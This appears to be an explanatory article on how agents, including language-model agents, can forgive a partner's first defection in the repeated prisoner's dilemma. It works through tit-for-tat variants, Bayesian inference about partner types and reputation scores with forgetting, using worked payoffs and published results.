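# Forgiveness and reputation repair after a first defection between AI agents

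## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the problem of a first defection

Two software agents, A and B, trade work every day. A cleans data for B, and B writes reports for A. Both deliver on day one, but on day two B delivers and A sends nothing. B must decide what to do on day three without knowing why. A's job may have crashed overnight, or A may have worked out that it can take the reports and give nothing back. Withholding the next report could wreck a good arrangement over an accident, but sending it invites A to withhold work again if A did so on purpose.

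Game theorists study this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each agent either cooperates (here, delivers) or defects (benefits itself at its partner's expense). A first defection is the first one an agent sees its partner make, by accident or on purpose.

The problem of a first defection arises for language-model agents, which are large language models that choose actions after receiving a situation and a history. They now carry out long tasks alongside other agents, and a crashed tool can look like a deliberate refusal from outside. No fixed rule specifies how they respond when a partner fails. The response comes from training and the prompt, so researchers have to use experiments to find out how these agents behave.

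### The game and its payoffs

In each round both agents choose at the same time. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, the reward (R). If both defect, each earns 1, the punishment (P). If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5, the temptation (T), and the cooperator earns 0, the "sucker's payoff" (S). *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes these values as conventional.

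| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In a single round, an agent that defects scores 5 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects, so defection scores higher either way. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Most definitions of the repeated game also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that agents can't do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. With these numbers, taking turns averages 2.5 per round, only slightly less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

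Repetition changes the incentives because a partner can respond tomorrow to today's defection. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first day and then copying whatever A did the day before. Let *w* be the probability, after any given day, that there will be another one. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it earns 5 that day and 0 the next, when B defects in return. Cooperating would have earned it 3 on each day. With the second day weighted by *w*, cooperating earns more when 3 + 3*w* > 5, so when *w* is above 2/3. Defecting for good earns A 5 once and 1 a day afterwards, which is worse than cooperating when *w* is above 1/2. An agent that cares only about its own points therefore does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat if the chance of another day is above two in three.

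The argument fails if both agents know which day is the last. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting on that day, so neither has a reason to cooperate on the day before, and so on back to day one.

Economists have proved much more general versions of this result, called the folk theorems, for players who care enough about the future. The theorems show that cooperation is possible, but they do not predict that players will cooperate. As Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

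### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament to find out how to play the repeated game well. He invited experts to submit computer programs, and 14 did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first. Axelrod published an analysis and ran a second tournament, in which he did not tell entrants how long the matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again, this time in a field of 63 programs, including the random one. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it resumes cooperating when its partner does, and its behavior is easy for a partner to work out.

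Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, so it can win a tournament only when total scores across many partners decide the winner. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to replay it with a group stage and a final, in all 756,756 possible draws. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of them, and the original runner-up won 30 percent. Tit-for-tat's victory in the second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the entries to run again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the repeats, so its original victory was not a fluke, though chance could have produced a different winner. When they widened the field to 272 strategies, many of them trained by machine learning, tit-for-tat did not make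 the top 16.

Neither tournament allowed for accidents, though, which is the important limit for studying a first defection. Opponents always saw the move a program chose, so a first defection could come from a rule or a random choice inside the program, but never from a cooperative move that went wrong.

### Errors, and the responses to them

Outside such contests, two kinds of accident happen, and they call for different remedies. The table shows both, along with the main responses to a defection. Each pair of letters represents one day, with A's action first. CC means that both cooperated, and DC means that A defected while B cooperated.

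| Term | Meaning | Line of play |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | An agent intends one action and carries out the other; both sides see the action that happened. | CC, DC, where A meant to deliver on day two |
| Perception error | An agent carries out the action it intended but its partner sees it wrongly, so the two hold different histories. | A's log: CC, CC. B's log: CC, DC |
| Leniency | An agent goes on cooperating right after its partner's defection. | CC, DC, CC: B lets day two pass |
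| Forgiveness | An agent resumes cooperation with a partner that has defected, after having punished it. | CC, DC, CD, CC: B punishes on day three and cooperates on day four |
| Contrition | An agent accepts retaliation for its own defection and does not retaliate in turn. | CC, DC, CD, CC: A takes the loss on day three and still cooperates on day four |
| Reputation repair | An agent with a bad record takes steps after which others treat it as a cooperator again. | A new partner E knows A's record. A delivers and E withholds, twice; then both deliver: CD, CD, CC |

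When an execution error changes an agent's move, its partner sees the move but can't tell that it was an accident. Fudenberg and colleagues built this condition into a laboratory game in which the computer sometimes flipped a player's move. Players learned when the computer had flipped their own move, but never when it had flipped their partner's. In the opening example, A can look at its own crash report, while B knows only that the delivery is missing.

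With a perception error, the agents don't even agree on whether A defected. A correctly believes it did nothing wrong, so when B stops delivering, this looks to A like an unprovoked attack. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of cooperation between parties with conflicting historical narratives, describes how each side then thinks the other owes it an apology, so neither will offer one. Contrition works well against execution errors, but it doesn't help here because neither agent has a defection on its own record to be contrite about.

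Fudenberg and colleagues use *leniency* to mean being slow to punish and *forgiveness* to mean being willing to cooperate again after punishing. A strategy can have either one without the other. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it punishes every defection, but only once. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is both. Grim, which defects forever after a single defection, is neither. A version of grim that waits for two rounds of defection before defecting forever is lenient but not forgiving.

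Forgiveness and contrition have the same line of play in the table because getting from CD on day three to CC on day four depends on both agents. B has to stop punishing, and A has to refrain from answering the punishment. Reputation repair also involves observers who were not part of the original quarrel. How an agent repairs its reputation depends on the assessment rule those observers use to assign good and bad reputations.

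### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Now let both agents play tit-for-tat, and let A's job crash on day two.

| Day | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (crash) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | D | C | 5 | 0 |

On day three B copies A's defection from day two, while A copies B's cooperation. On day four they swap, and the alternation continues because each agent copies what the other did the day before. Both agents are forgiving in the narrow sense that each goes back to cooperating every second day, but never on the same day. Leniency from B on day three or contrition from A on day four would have ended the cycle. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call the result a "long vendetta".

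While the alternation lasts, each agent averages 2.5 points a day. It lasts until another error occurs, and that error may go either way. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated on the same day and peace returns. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both have defected, and both go on defecting every day until a further error puts them back into alternation. Over a long run with rare errors the pair spends half its days alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average is

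½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a day,

against 3 for unbroken cooperation. Permanent defection would have given them 1, so the errors eat up 0.75 of the 2 points that cooperation was worth. Two agents that tossed a coin every morning would also average 2.25, a comparison that *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* draws as well.

Making errors rarer delays the damage but does not raise the long-run figure. If each action goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance that a given tit-for-tat agent cooperates on day *t* is (1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t*)/2, which starts near 1 and falls towards one half for any *e* above zero. At an error rate of 1 percent, the first error comes after about fifty days on average, and the expected payoff falls to 2.58 by day 50 and 2.38 by day 100. Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau (2024), in *Diffusion and pattern formation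 in spatial games*, found the same drop in simulation. In games of 1,000 moves, two tit-for-tat players averaged about 3.0 when errors were very rare and about 2.25 when they were common. The fall began at around one error per thousand moves, the rate at which a typical game contains at least one.

Other payoffs can make the loss larger. In the donation game, a simpler variant in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, two error-free tit-for-tat players each earn *b* − *c* a round. *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* (2017) reports that any positive error rate halves this payoff in the long run.

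The tournament results show the effect too. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament and flipped 1 percent of all moves, tit-for-tat fell below tenth place among the programs it had originally beaten. One program that overtook it was Otto Borufsen's entry, third in the original contest, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has a routine for breaking out of alternating defections. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, less than tit-for-tat's 70, so the results don't establish that the more forgiving program wins once there are errors. Knight and colleagues admit that the comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have included error correction if Axelrod had announced that there would be noise.

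### Two ways to fail

B could therefore go wrong on day three by starting a round of retaliation that neither agent wanted and neither can stop. The obvious solution is not to retaliate against the first defection. If both agents play tit-for-two-tats, B loses the 3 points it would have earned on day two had A not crashed, but both cooperate again on day three.

The other mistake is to forgive a defection that A made on purpose. If B plays tit-for-two-tats, A can defect every second day without being punished, because it never defects twice in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues included this alternating strategy in their analysis for that reason. A then averages 4 points a day and B averages 1.5, less than the 2.5 B would get in the vendetta. The extra point a day that A gains over mutual cooperation measures B's exploitability, which is how much a partner can gain at an agent's expense by defecting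 and relying on its forgiveness. An agent that forgives everything does even worse, since it gets 0 against a partner that always defects.

Some rules are more forgiving, such as generous tit-for-tat, which responds to a defection by cooperating with a fixed probability. But any rule that is more lenient toward accidents also lets a deliberate defector get away with some defections, unless the agent can tell the two apart. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) addresses this problem for software agents in the noisy game. On the morning of day three, B has very little evidence to go on. Its log shows CC, DC whether A's job crashed or A has just begun to defect every second day.

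## Theory: what one defection reveals about a partner

B can't tell for certain from its log whether A is honest, but the log does change the odds. Once B has decided what kinds of partner it might be facing, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much.

### Bayes' rule for two types of partner

Suppose there are only two kinds. A cooperator means to cooperate every day and fails by accident on 5 percent of days. An opportunist defects on half of all days, at random. Before they start, B puts the chance that A is an opportunist at 10 percent. If A defects on day one, the chance becomes

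P(opportunist | defection) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 53 percent.

Longer histories are easier to handle as odds. The odds of opportunism start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. Each defection multiplies them by 0.5/0.05 = 10, because an opportunist is ten times as likely to defect as a cooperator. Each cooperative day multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, about 0.526. Five cooperative days lower the odds to 0.0045, and a defection on day six raises them to 0.045, which is a probability of about 4 percent. In the opening example, A delivered once and then failed, so B's estimate of the probability that A is an opportunist is 37 percent.

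One defection therefore cancels the evidence from about 3.6 cooperative days. It counts for more than a cooperative day because accidents are rare, not because B was told to take bad news more seriously. B can't interpret a defection without some idea of how often honest jobs crash. If cooperators failed on 20 percent of days, a defection would cancel only about two cooperative days, and a failure on day one would raise the chance of opportunism to just 22 percent.

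### Why early mistakes cost more

The order of events doesn't change the final odds, so a defection followed by five cooperative days also leaves B's estimate at 4 percent. An early mistake harms A more because B has to choose its next move while the estimate is still 53 percent. If B stops cooperating then, A may never get the five days it needs to bring the estimate down.

A's later behavior also becomes harder to interpret, since an honest partner that plays tit-for-tat will defect in return. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that allows for this. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer its partner's motives, given a known rate of action errors, and takes into account what the partner probably believes about it. In one of the paper's games, a player can give up 1 point to give another player 3. If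 Alice refuses without provocation, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish, but if he refused her first, he considers it about equally likely that she is selfish or reciprocating.

People also seem to learn most from early evidence. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* describes a model in which each surprise changes a belief in proportion to how uncertain that belief still is. The model accounted for 87 percent of the variance in laboratory participants' predictions about how willing other people were to cause harm, and it outperformed a model with a fixed learning rate.

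### Opportunists that build trust first

So far, a good record has protected A because an opportunist would probably have defected earlier. But suppose opportunists behave exactly like cooperators for five days and only then start defecting half the time. Five good days then give B no evidence about which type A is, and a defection on day six raises B's probability that A is an opportunist from 10 percent to 53 percent, just as it would on day one. If B thinks only half of all opportunists are this patient, the probability after a day-six defection is 37 percent.

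Fraudsters have used this method. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) recount in *The Beta Reputation System* how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favorably and making honest sales first.

A subtler opportunist can exploit the two-type model. If A defects every fifth day, each five-day cycle multiplies the odds of opportunism by 10 × 0.526⁴, or about 0.77. B therefore becomes more certain with each cycle that A is honest, although A defects four times as often as an honest partner would. The same happens at any steady defection rate below about 22 percent, because such a partner resembles an honest one more than an opportunist, and B has no third type to consider.

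One remedy is to consider many more types of partner. *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) simulates a player that estimates two numbers: how often its partner cooperates after being treated well, and how often after being treated badly. The player starts by treating every combination on a grid of possible values as equally likely. Its estimates were still getting sharper between round 50 and round 500, so the method is of little use early on, such as on day three.

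### How many remaining days justify another try

A belief of 53 percent doesn't yet tell B what to do. That depends on the payoffs and on how long the arrangement might last. Let *p* be the probability that A is an opportunist and *n* the number of days left, including today. B can defect from now on, or it can cooperate today and see what happens. Assume the following:

- A cooperator resumes steady cooperation if B cooperates today, and defects for good if B defects.
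- An opportunist defects on every remaining day. B discovers this today and defects from tomorrow.
- There are no further accidents.

With the usual payoffs, trying again with a cooperator earns B 3*n* points, and giving up earns 5 today and 1 a day afterwards, or *n* + 4. Trying again is better by 2*n* − 4. With an opportunist, trying again costs B a single point, because it gets 0 today instead of 1. B should therefore cooperate when (1 − *p*)(2*n* − 4) > *p*, which rearranges to

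*n* > 2 + ½ × *p*/(1 − *p*).

| A's record so far | Chance that A is an opportunist | Fewest days left that justify another try |
|---|---|---|
| Five cooperative days, then a defection | 4% | 3 |
| One cooperative day, then a defection | 37% | 3 |
| A defection on day one | 53% | 3 |
| Defections on days one and two | 92% | 8 |
| Defections on days one, two and three | 99% | 58 |

With these payoffs, B should forgive a first defection even when it thinks A is probably an opportunist, because trying again risks one point, while giving up on a cooperator loses two points a day. The second and third defections should change B's behavior. The answer after a day-one defection is still three days if the opportunist cooperates half the time, as in the original example, and the accident rate stays at 5 percent.

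Higher stakes change the result a good deal. If B lost 20 points when A defected, instead of earning 0, B would need 14 days to justify another try after a day-one defection. The calculation also ignores what A learns from B's patience. An opportunist that knows B gives second chances can defect once without losing B's cooperation, and can do the same to every other agent that reasons like B.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use an agent that multiplies its partner's payoff by its belief that the partner is the same kind of agent, then adds the result to its own payoff. In the game where giving up 1 point gives the other player 3, the agent gives whenever that belief exceeds one third. The belief starts at one half, so the agent begins by cooperating. In their evolutionary simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this agent outcompeted fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and kept cooperation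 going over a wider range of error rates.

The player that Patra and colleagues simulated copies its estimate, cooperating as often as it thinks its partner would. They also tried versions that cooperate more or less often than the estimate. The stingier version held out against more rival strategies, while the more generous one did better when cooperation produced large benefits relative to its cost. In a follow-up, *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, defection also depletes a shared resource. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) report there that the copying version raised cooperation and dominated its rivals when ordinary tit-for-tat was absent from the population. These results support using inference, but they don't establish one best level of generosity.

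### The beta reputation score

Many working systems skip the types and count good and bad acts instead. Jøsang and Ismail's score treats a partner as having some unknown, fixed probability of behaving well. With *r* good acts and *s* bad ones on record, and every probability equally likely at the start, the expected value is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good acts and one bad act scores 0.8. Unlike the two-type calculation, this score weights good and bad acts equally.

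The underlying model assumes that a partner's behavior never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new act, the system multiplies both old counts by λ. At λ = 1 all acts count equally, and at λ = 0 only the latest act counts. The table shows an agent that behaves well ten times, fails once and then behaves well again.

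| Point in the record | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten good acts | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.750 |
| After the failure | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.500 |
| One good act later | 0.857 | 0.793 | 0.625 |
| Three good acts later | 0.875 | 0.822 | 0.719 |
| Five good acts later | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.742 |
| Ten good acts later | 0.913 | 0.876 | 0.750 |

Without forgetting, an agent that fails after *m* good acts needs *m* + 1 more to regain its old score, here eleven. With mild forgetting (λ = 0.9) it needs twelve, because the earlier good acts have faded more than the recent failure. Forgetting does help an agent with a long bad record. After ten failures in a row, an agent needs ten good acts to return to a score of 0.5 without forgetting, but only five at λ = 0.9.

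Forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can build up. At λ = 0.9, even an endless run of good acts can't raise the score above 0.917, so the eBay method is less effective. But a long good record also gives honest agents less protection when they fail. After a hundred good acts, one failure lowers the score by about 0.01 without forgetting and about 0.08 with it.

Designers of language-model agents still use the method. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate repeatedly. Each one counts the good and bad acts in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score. Old evidence loses weight after every episode, even one with nothing new to count. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, shrinks the starting values along with the counts. An inactive agent therefore keeps its score, but the score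 rests on less evidence, so the agent's next act changes it more.

Forgetting can also depend on elapsed time. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), trust scores drift towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. After a month of inactivity, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 and a score of 0.1 rises to 0.3. An offender can therefore recover much of its standing by waiting instead of cooperating.

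### Models in which bad acts weigh more

Some modelers think trust falls faster than it recovers, and they build this into their update rules. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model firms that cooperate and compete at once. They track trust, *T*, and the damage from past violations, *R*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If we ignore a term for how much one firm depends on the other, a fully cooperative act raises trust by 0.1 × (1 − *T*) × (1 − *R*), and a full violation lowers it by 0.3 × *T*. A violation also raises *R*, which then decays by about 3 percent per period.

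The paper reports as a finding that bad acts weigh a median of three times as much as good ones across 78,125 combinations of settings. But this figure is just the ratio of two rates that the researchers chose themselves, one centered on 0.3 and the other on 0.1.

A bigger problem is that Pant and Yu's conclusion about recovery conflicts with their own results. They write that damaged reputation creates a "trust ceiling" that keeps relationships from returning to where they were before a violation. But in their results table, the median recovery after 35 cooperative periods is 111 percent of the earlier level, and more than three quarters of the combinations exceeded 100 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the maximum recovery after severe violations at 54 percent, though the lowest value in the table is 79 percent.

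The ceiling doesn't hold because, in the equations, the factor (1 − *R*) slows the growth of trust without capping it, and the damage itself fades. Under the paper's typical settings, if an agent with trust of 0.9 commits one full violation, its trust falls to 0.63. Trust then takes 23 fully cooperative periods to return to 0.9, compared with 13 without the damage term, and keeps rising after that.

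Pant and Yu also simulated the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan, which fell into crisis in 2018. Simulated trust ended at 0.45, compared with 0.95 to 1.0 before the crisis, and they take this as evidence of a permanent limit on recovery. But trust was still climbing when the run stopped, so the model supports slow recovery with no permanent limit. There were also no measurements of real trust to compare the simulation with.

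Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, separate what an agent believes about a partner from how confidently it acts on that belief. Confidence rises whenever the partner does what the agent predicted, so the agent can become as confident with a partner that reliably defects as with one that reliably cooperates. The agent keeps a separate confidence level for each of four scripted partners and decides whom to invest with, and how much. They conclude that confidence built up while a partner was friendly can keep influencing the agent's choices after the partner turns hostile.

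Shah and Pashea also tested repair with a partner that cooperated for 80 rounds, turned exploitative for 40 and then went back to cooperating. Across five versions of the agent, payoffs late in the repair phase were 99 to 106 percent of their level before the betrayal. The version without the confidence mechanism reached 104 percent and chose the reformed partner in 59 percent of rounds, within the other versions' range of 53 to 68 percent. The betrayal therefore did no lasting harm to earnings, and the mechanism wasn't needed for recovery. Shah and Pashea claim only that renewed contact, confidence and earnings can recover separately. The figures fit that claim, since the version that returned to the partner soonest, after 3.5 rounds on average, had the lowest payoff recovery.

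Their paper also describes trust as quick to collapse and slow to rebuild, but this pattern was scripted into the partners. A hostile partner has only a 5 percent chance per round of becoming trusting, even if the agent invests the maximum. The repair test bypassed this slow recovery by switching the partner directly back to trusting.

Experiments with people give some reason to doubt that a bad first impression should be hard to change. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews experiments in which participants watched strangers decide whether to give someone painful electric shocks for money. Participants were less certain about the character of strangers who behaved badly, and revised their predictions about them faster. An agent that formed impressions this way would stay alert for worse behavior after a first defection, but would also notice sooner if its partner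 had gone back to cooperating.

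## Theory: rules that forgive without asking who was at fault

These methods all require B to keep an estimate of its partner. Much of the theory of the repeated game instead studies fixed rules that base B's next move on the last day or two of play, whatever caused the defection.

### Memory-one notation

A memory-one strategy sets an agent's chance of cooperating based only on the last round's outcome. It consists of four numbers, which are the chances of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move listed first. When A's job crashes on day two, B uses its CD number on day three and A uses its DC number.

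| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | *q* | 1 | *q* |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger, called grim above, cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Forgiver punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, whatever its partner did in the meantime. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named it in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*.

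The last three numbers are return rates, the chances that an agent cooperates after a given bad outcome. On day three, B is in the CD column, where four of the five rules always defect and only generous tit-for-tat might cooperate despite the crash. The other four differ in the last two columns, which determine whether the punishment ever stops.

Tit-for-two-tats doesn't fit in the table because it needs two days of history. Nobody entered it in Axelrod's first tournament, but *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) says it would have won.

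If execution errors flip 1 percent of moves, a 1 in the table becomes 0.99 and a 0 becomes 0.01. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) gives the general formula, in which an error rate *e* changes an intended probability *p* to (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*).

### One accident between two copies of each rule

Suppose A and B follow the same rule and move at the same time, and A's job crashes on day two. Each pair lists A's move first.

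| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 (crash) | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Forgiver | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Generous tit-for-tat (a typical run) | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-two-tats | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC |

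Two grim-trigger players never recover. Even A, which caused the accident, defects from then on, because its DC number is 0.

Sigmund's *The Social Life of Automata* (1998) explains how win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation through a round of mutual defection. A earned 5 on day two, so it defects again. B earned 0, so it switches to defection. Both earn 1 on day three, so both switch, and cooperation resumes on day four. Neither agent has apologized or worked out what went wrong. Hilbe and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as the only memory-one rule that maintains mutual cooperation, always punishes a defection, and restores cooperation with a copy of itself after at most one further round.

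Generous tit-for-tat breaks the alternation by chance. On each day after the accident, one agent is due to retaliate, and it cooperates instead with probability *q*. Mutual cooperation therefore takes 1/*q* days to return on average, or three days if *q* is 1/3.

The two agents' combined loss from the accident depends on the rule they follow. Mutual cooperation would have earned them 6 points a day between them. Under tit-for-two-tats they lose 1 point in total, because they earn 5 on day two instead of 6. Under generous tit-for-tat with *q* = 1/3 they lose 3 on average, 1 for the crash and 1 for each of two days of retaliation. Under win-stay, lose-shift they lose 5, and B bears the whole loss, because A earns 5 on day two and 1 on day three, the same total as for two days of cooperation.

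### Why Forgiver needs the players to take turns

Forgiver does little better than tit-for-tat in the table because each agent punishes on a day when the other is cooperating. B punishes A on day three while A cooperates. On day four B cooperates again, but A punishes B for day three, so B punishes A again on day five. Another error always ends the cycle because it produces either CC or DD, and Forgiver cooperates after both. Tit-for-tat players return to mutual cooperation only if the error produces CC. When errors are rare, two Forgiver players spend half their days in mutual cooperation and half taking turns defecting, for an average of 2.75 points.

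Zagorsky and colleagues studied a game in which the players move in turn, each after seeing the other's latest move. A player in their model doesn't notice its own mistakes. One accident between two Forgiver players then goes like this:

| Round | A moves first | B replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | D (accident) | D |
| 3 | D | C |
| 4 | C | C |

A believes that it cooperated in round two, so it punishes B's reply. B's own last move was a defection when that punishment arrives, and Forgiver always cooperates after its own defection, so B doesn't retaliate. A then cooperates for the same reason, and the retaliation has ended by round four.

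Win-stay, lose-shift loses its advantage when agents take turns. In the simultaneous game, it recovers from an error because both agents defect in the same round and both switch to cooperation in the next. Agents that take turns never switch together, and after one error each cooperates only on every third move until another error occurs. Whether two agents act simultaneously or in turn can therefore matter as much as how forgiving they are.

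### How much generosity is safe

The highest safe value of *q* in generous tit-for-tat depends on what A could gain by cheating a partner that uses the rule, assuming the arrangement lasts long enough for A to care about its average points per day.

A could defect every day. B would cooperate with probability *q* each time, so A would average *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. This is no better than steady cooperation, which pays R, as long as

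*q* ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs the limit is 2/4, or 1/2.

A could also defect once and then cooperate again. It gains T − R on the day of the defection. On the next day B retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs A the difference between R and S. B then sees that A has cooperated and does the same. Cheating once doesn't pay if (1 − *q*)(R − S) ≥ T − R, which rearranges to

*q* ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

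This limit is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. B has to deter both kinds of cheating, so the greatest safe generosity is the smaller of the two:

*q* = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)] = 1/3.

Szabó and Fáth credit the formula to Per Molander in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Molander showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage that errors do to tit-for-tat, without inviting exploitation.

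The limit of one third depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, with cost *c* and benefit *b*, both limits equal 1 − *c*/*b*, so if the benefit is three times the cost, B can safely forgive two defections in three. The limit also shrinks when the arrangement may end soon, because A might escape retaliation. If the chance of another day is *w*, the second condition becomes *q* ≤ 1 − 2/(3*w*) with the usual payoffs. The limit is about 0.26 at *w* = 0.9 and zero at *w* = 2/3, where B must play plain tit-for-tat.

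"Safe" here means only that A gains nothing by cheating. It doesn't protect B from a partner that cheats anyway. If A defects every second day against *q* = 1/3, A averages 3 points, the same as it would by cooperating, while B's average falls from 3 to 2.17. A spiteful or badly programmed partner could do this without losing points, so a cautious designer would set *q* somewhat below the limit.

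That caution lowers scores only slightly. At an error rate of 1 percent, two agents with *q* = 0.1 cooperate 92 percent of the time and average 2.91 points.

### Payoffs with a copy and with a cheat

If a rule responds only to the partner's last move, its long-run chance of cooperating with a copy of itself is *u* = *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*), where *p* is its chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and *q* is its chance of cooperating after the partner defects. With a 1 percent execution error rate, tit-for-tat has *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01, so *u* = 0.01/0.02, or 50 percent. Generous tit-for-tat has *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.337, so *u* = 0.337/0.347, or 97 percent.

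With the usual payoffs, Szabó and Fáth's payoff formula reduces to 1 + 3*u* − *u*². It gives 2.97 points a day for generous tit-for-tat, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat. Similar calculations for the other rules give the first two columns of figures below. The last two columns show long-run average points in an error-free game against a deliberate cheat, first the cheat's and then the agent's.

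| Rule | Cooperation with a copy, 1% errors | Points with a copy, 1% errors | Partner always defects | Partner defects every second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1% | 1.04 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Forgiver | 75% | 2.74 | 3 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 | 3 / 0.5 | 2.25 / 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 / 0.67 | 3 / 2.17 |
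| Tit-for-two-tats | 99% | 2.99 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1.5 |

Tit-for-two-tats does best when paired with a copy of itself, but it is the only rule here against which a cheater can score more than the 3 points for steady cooperation. Its leniency follows a pattern, so a partner can time its defections to exploit it. Sigmund therefore recommends forgiving at random. However, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that random responses are unpopular in public policy.

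Tit-for-two-tats can also lose badly to a partner that isn't designed to exploit it. Yi and colleagues found a four-day cycle against win-stay, lose-shift in which tit-for-two-tats plays C, C, D, D while its partner plays D, D, D, C. Tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5 points a day and its partner 2.75. One accidental defection by either agent is enough to start the cycle. The win-stay player keeps defecting because it goes unpunished at first, and by the time it cooperates, tit-for-two-tats is retaliating.

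Win-stay, lose-shift has the opposite weakness. It handles occasional defection well, but against a partner that always defects, it tries cooperation every second round and earns 0 each time. Its partner averages (T + P)/2. Sigmund says a population of win-stay players can resist such defectors if 2R > T + P. With the usual payoffs, both sides of this inequality equal 6, so the defector only ties. If there is any chance that the game will end, the defector earns more, because it receives its 5 before its 1.

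A small change to the rule breaks the tie. After mutual defection, the agent cooperates with probability *x* instead of always. It then cooperates with an always-defecting partner on a fraction *x*/(1 + *x*) of days. At *x* = 0.9 the partner averages 2.89, and cooperation between two agents using the changed rule still returns quickly after an accident.

Yi and colleagues also found that no deterministic memory-one rule has all three of these properties: it restores cooperation with a copy of itself, never lets a partner come out ahead over a repeating cycle, and takes advantage of partners that cooperate unconditionally.

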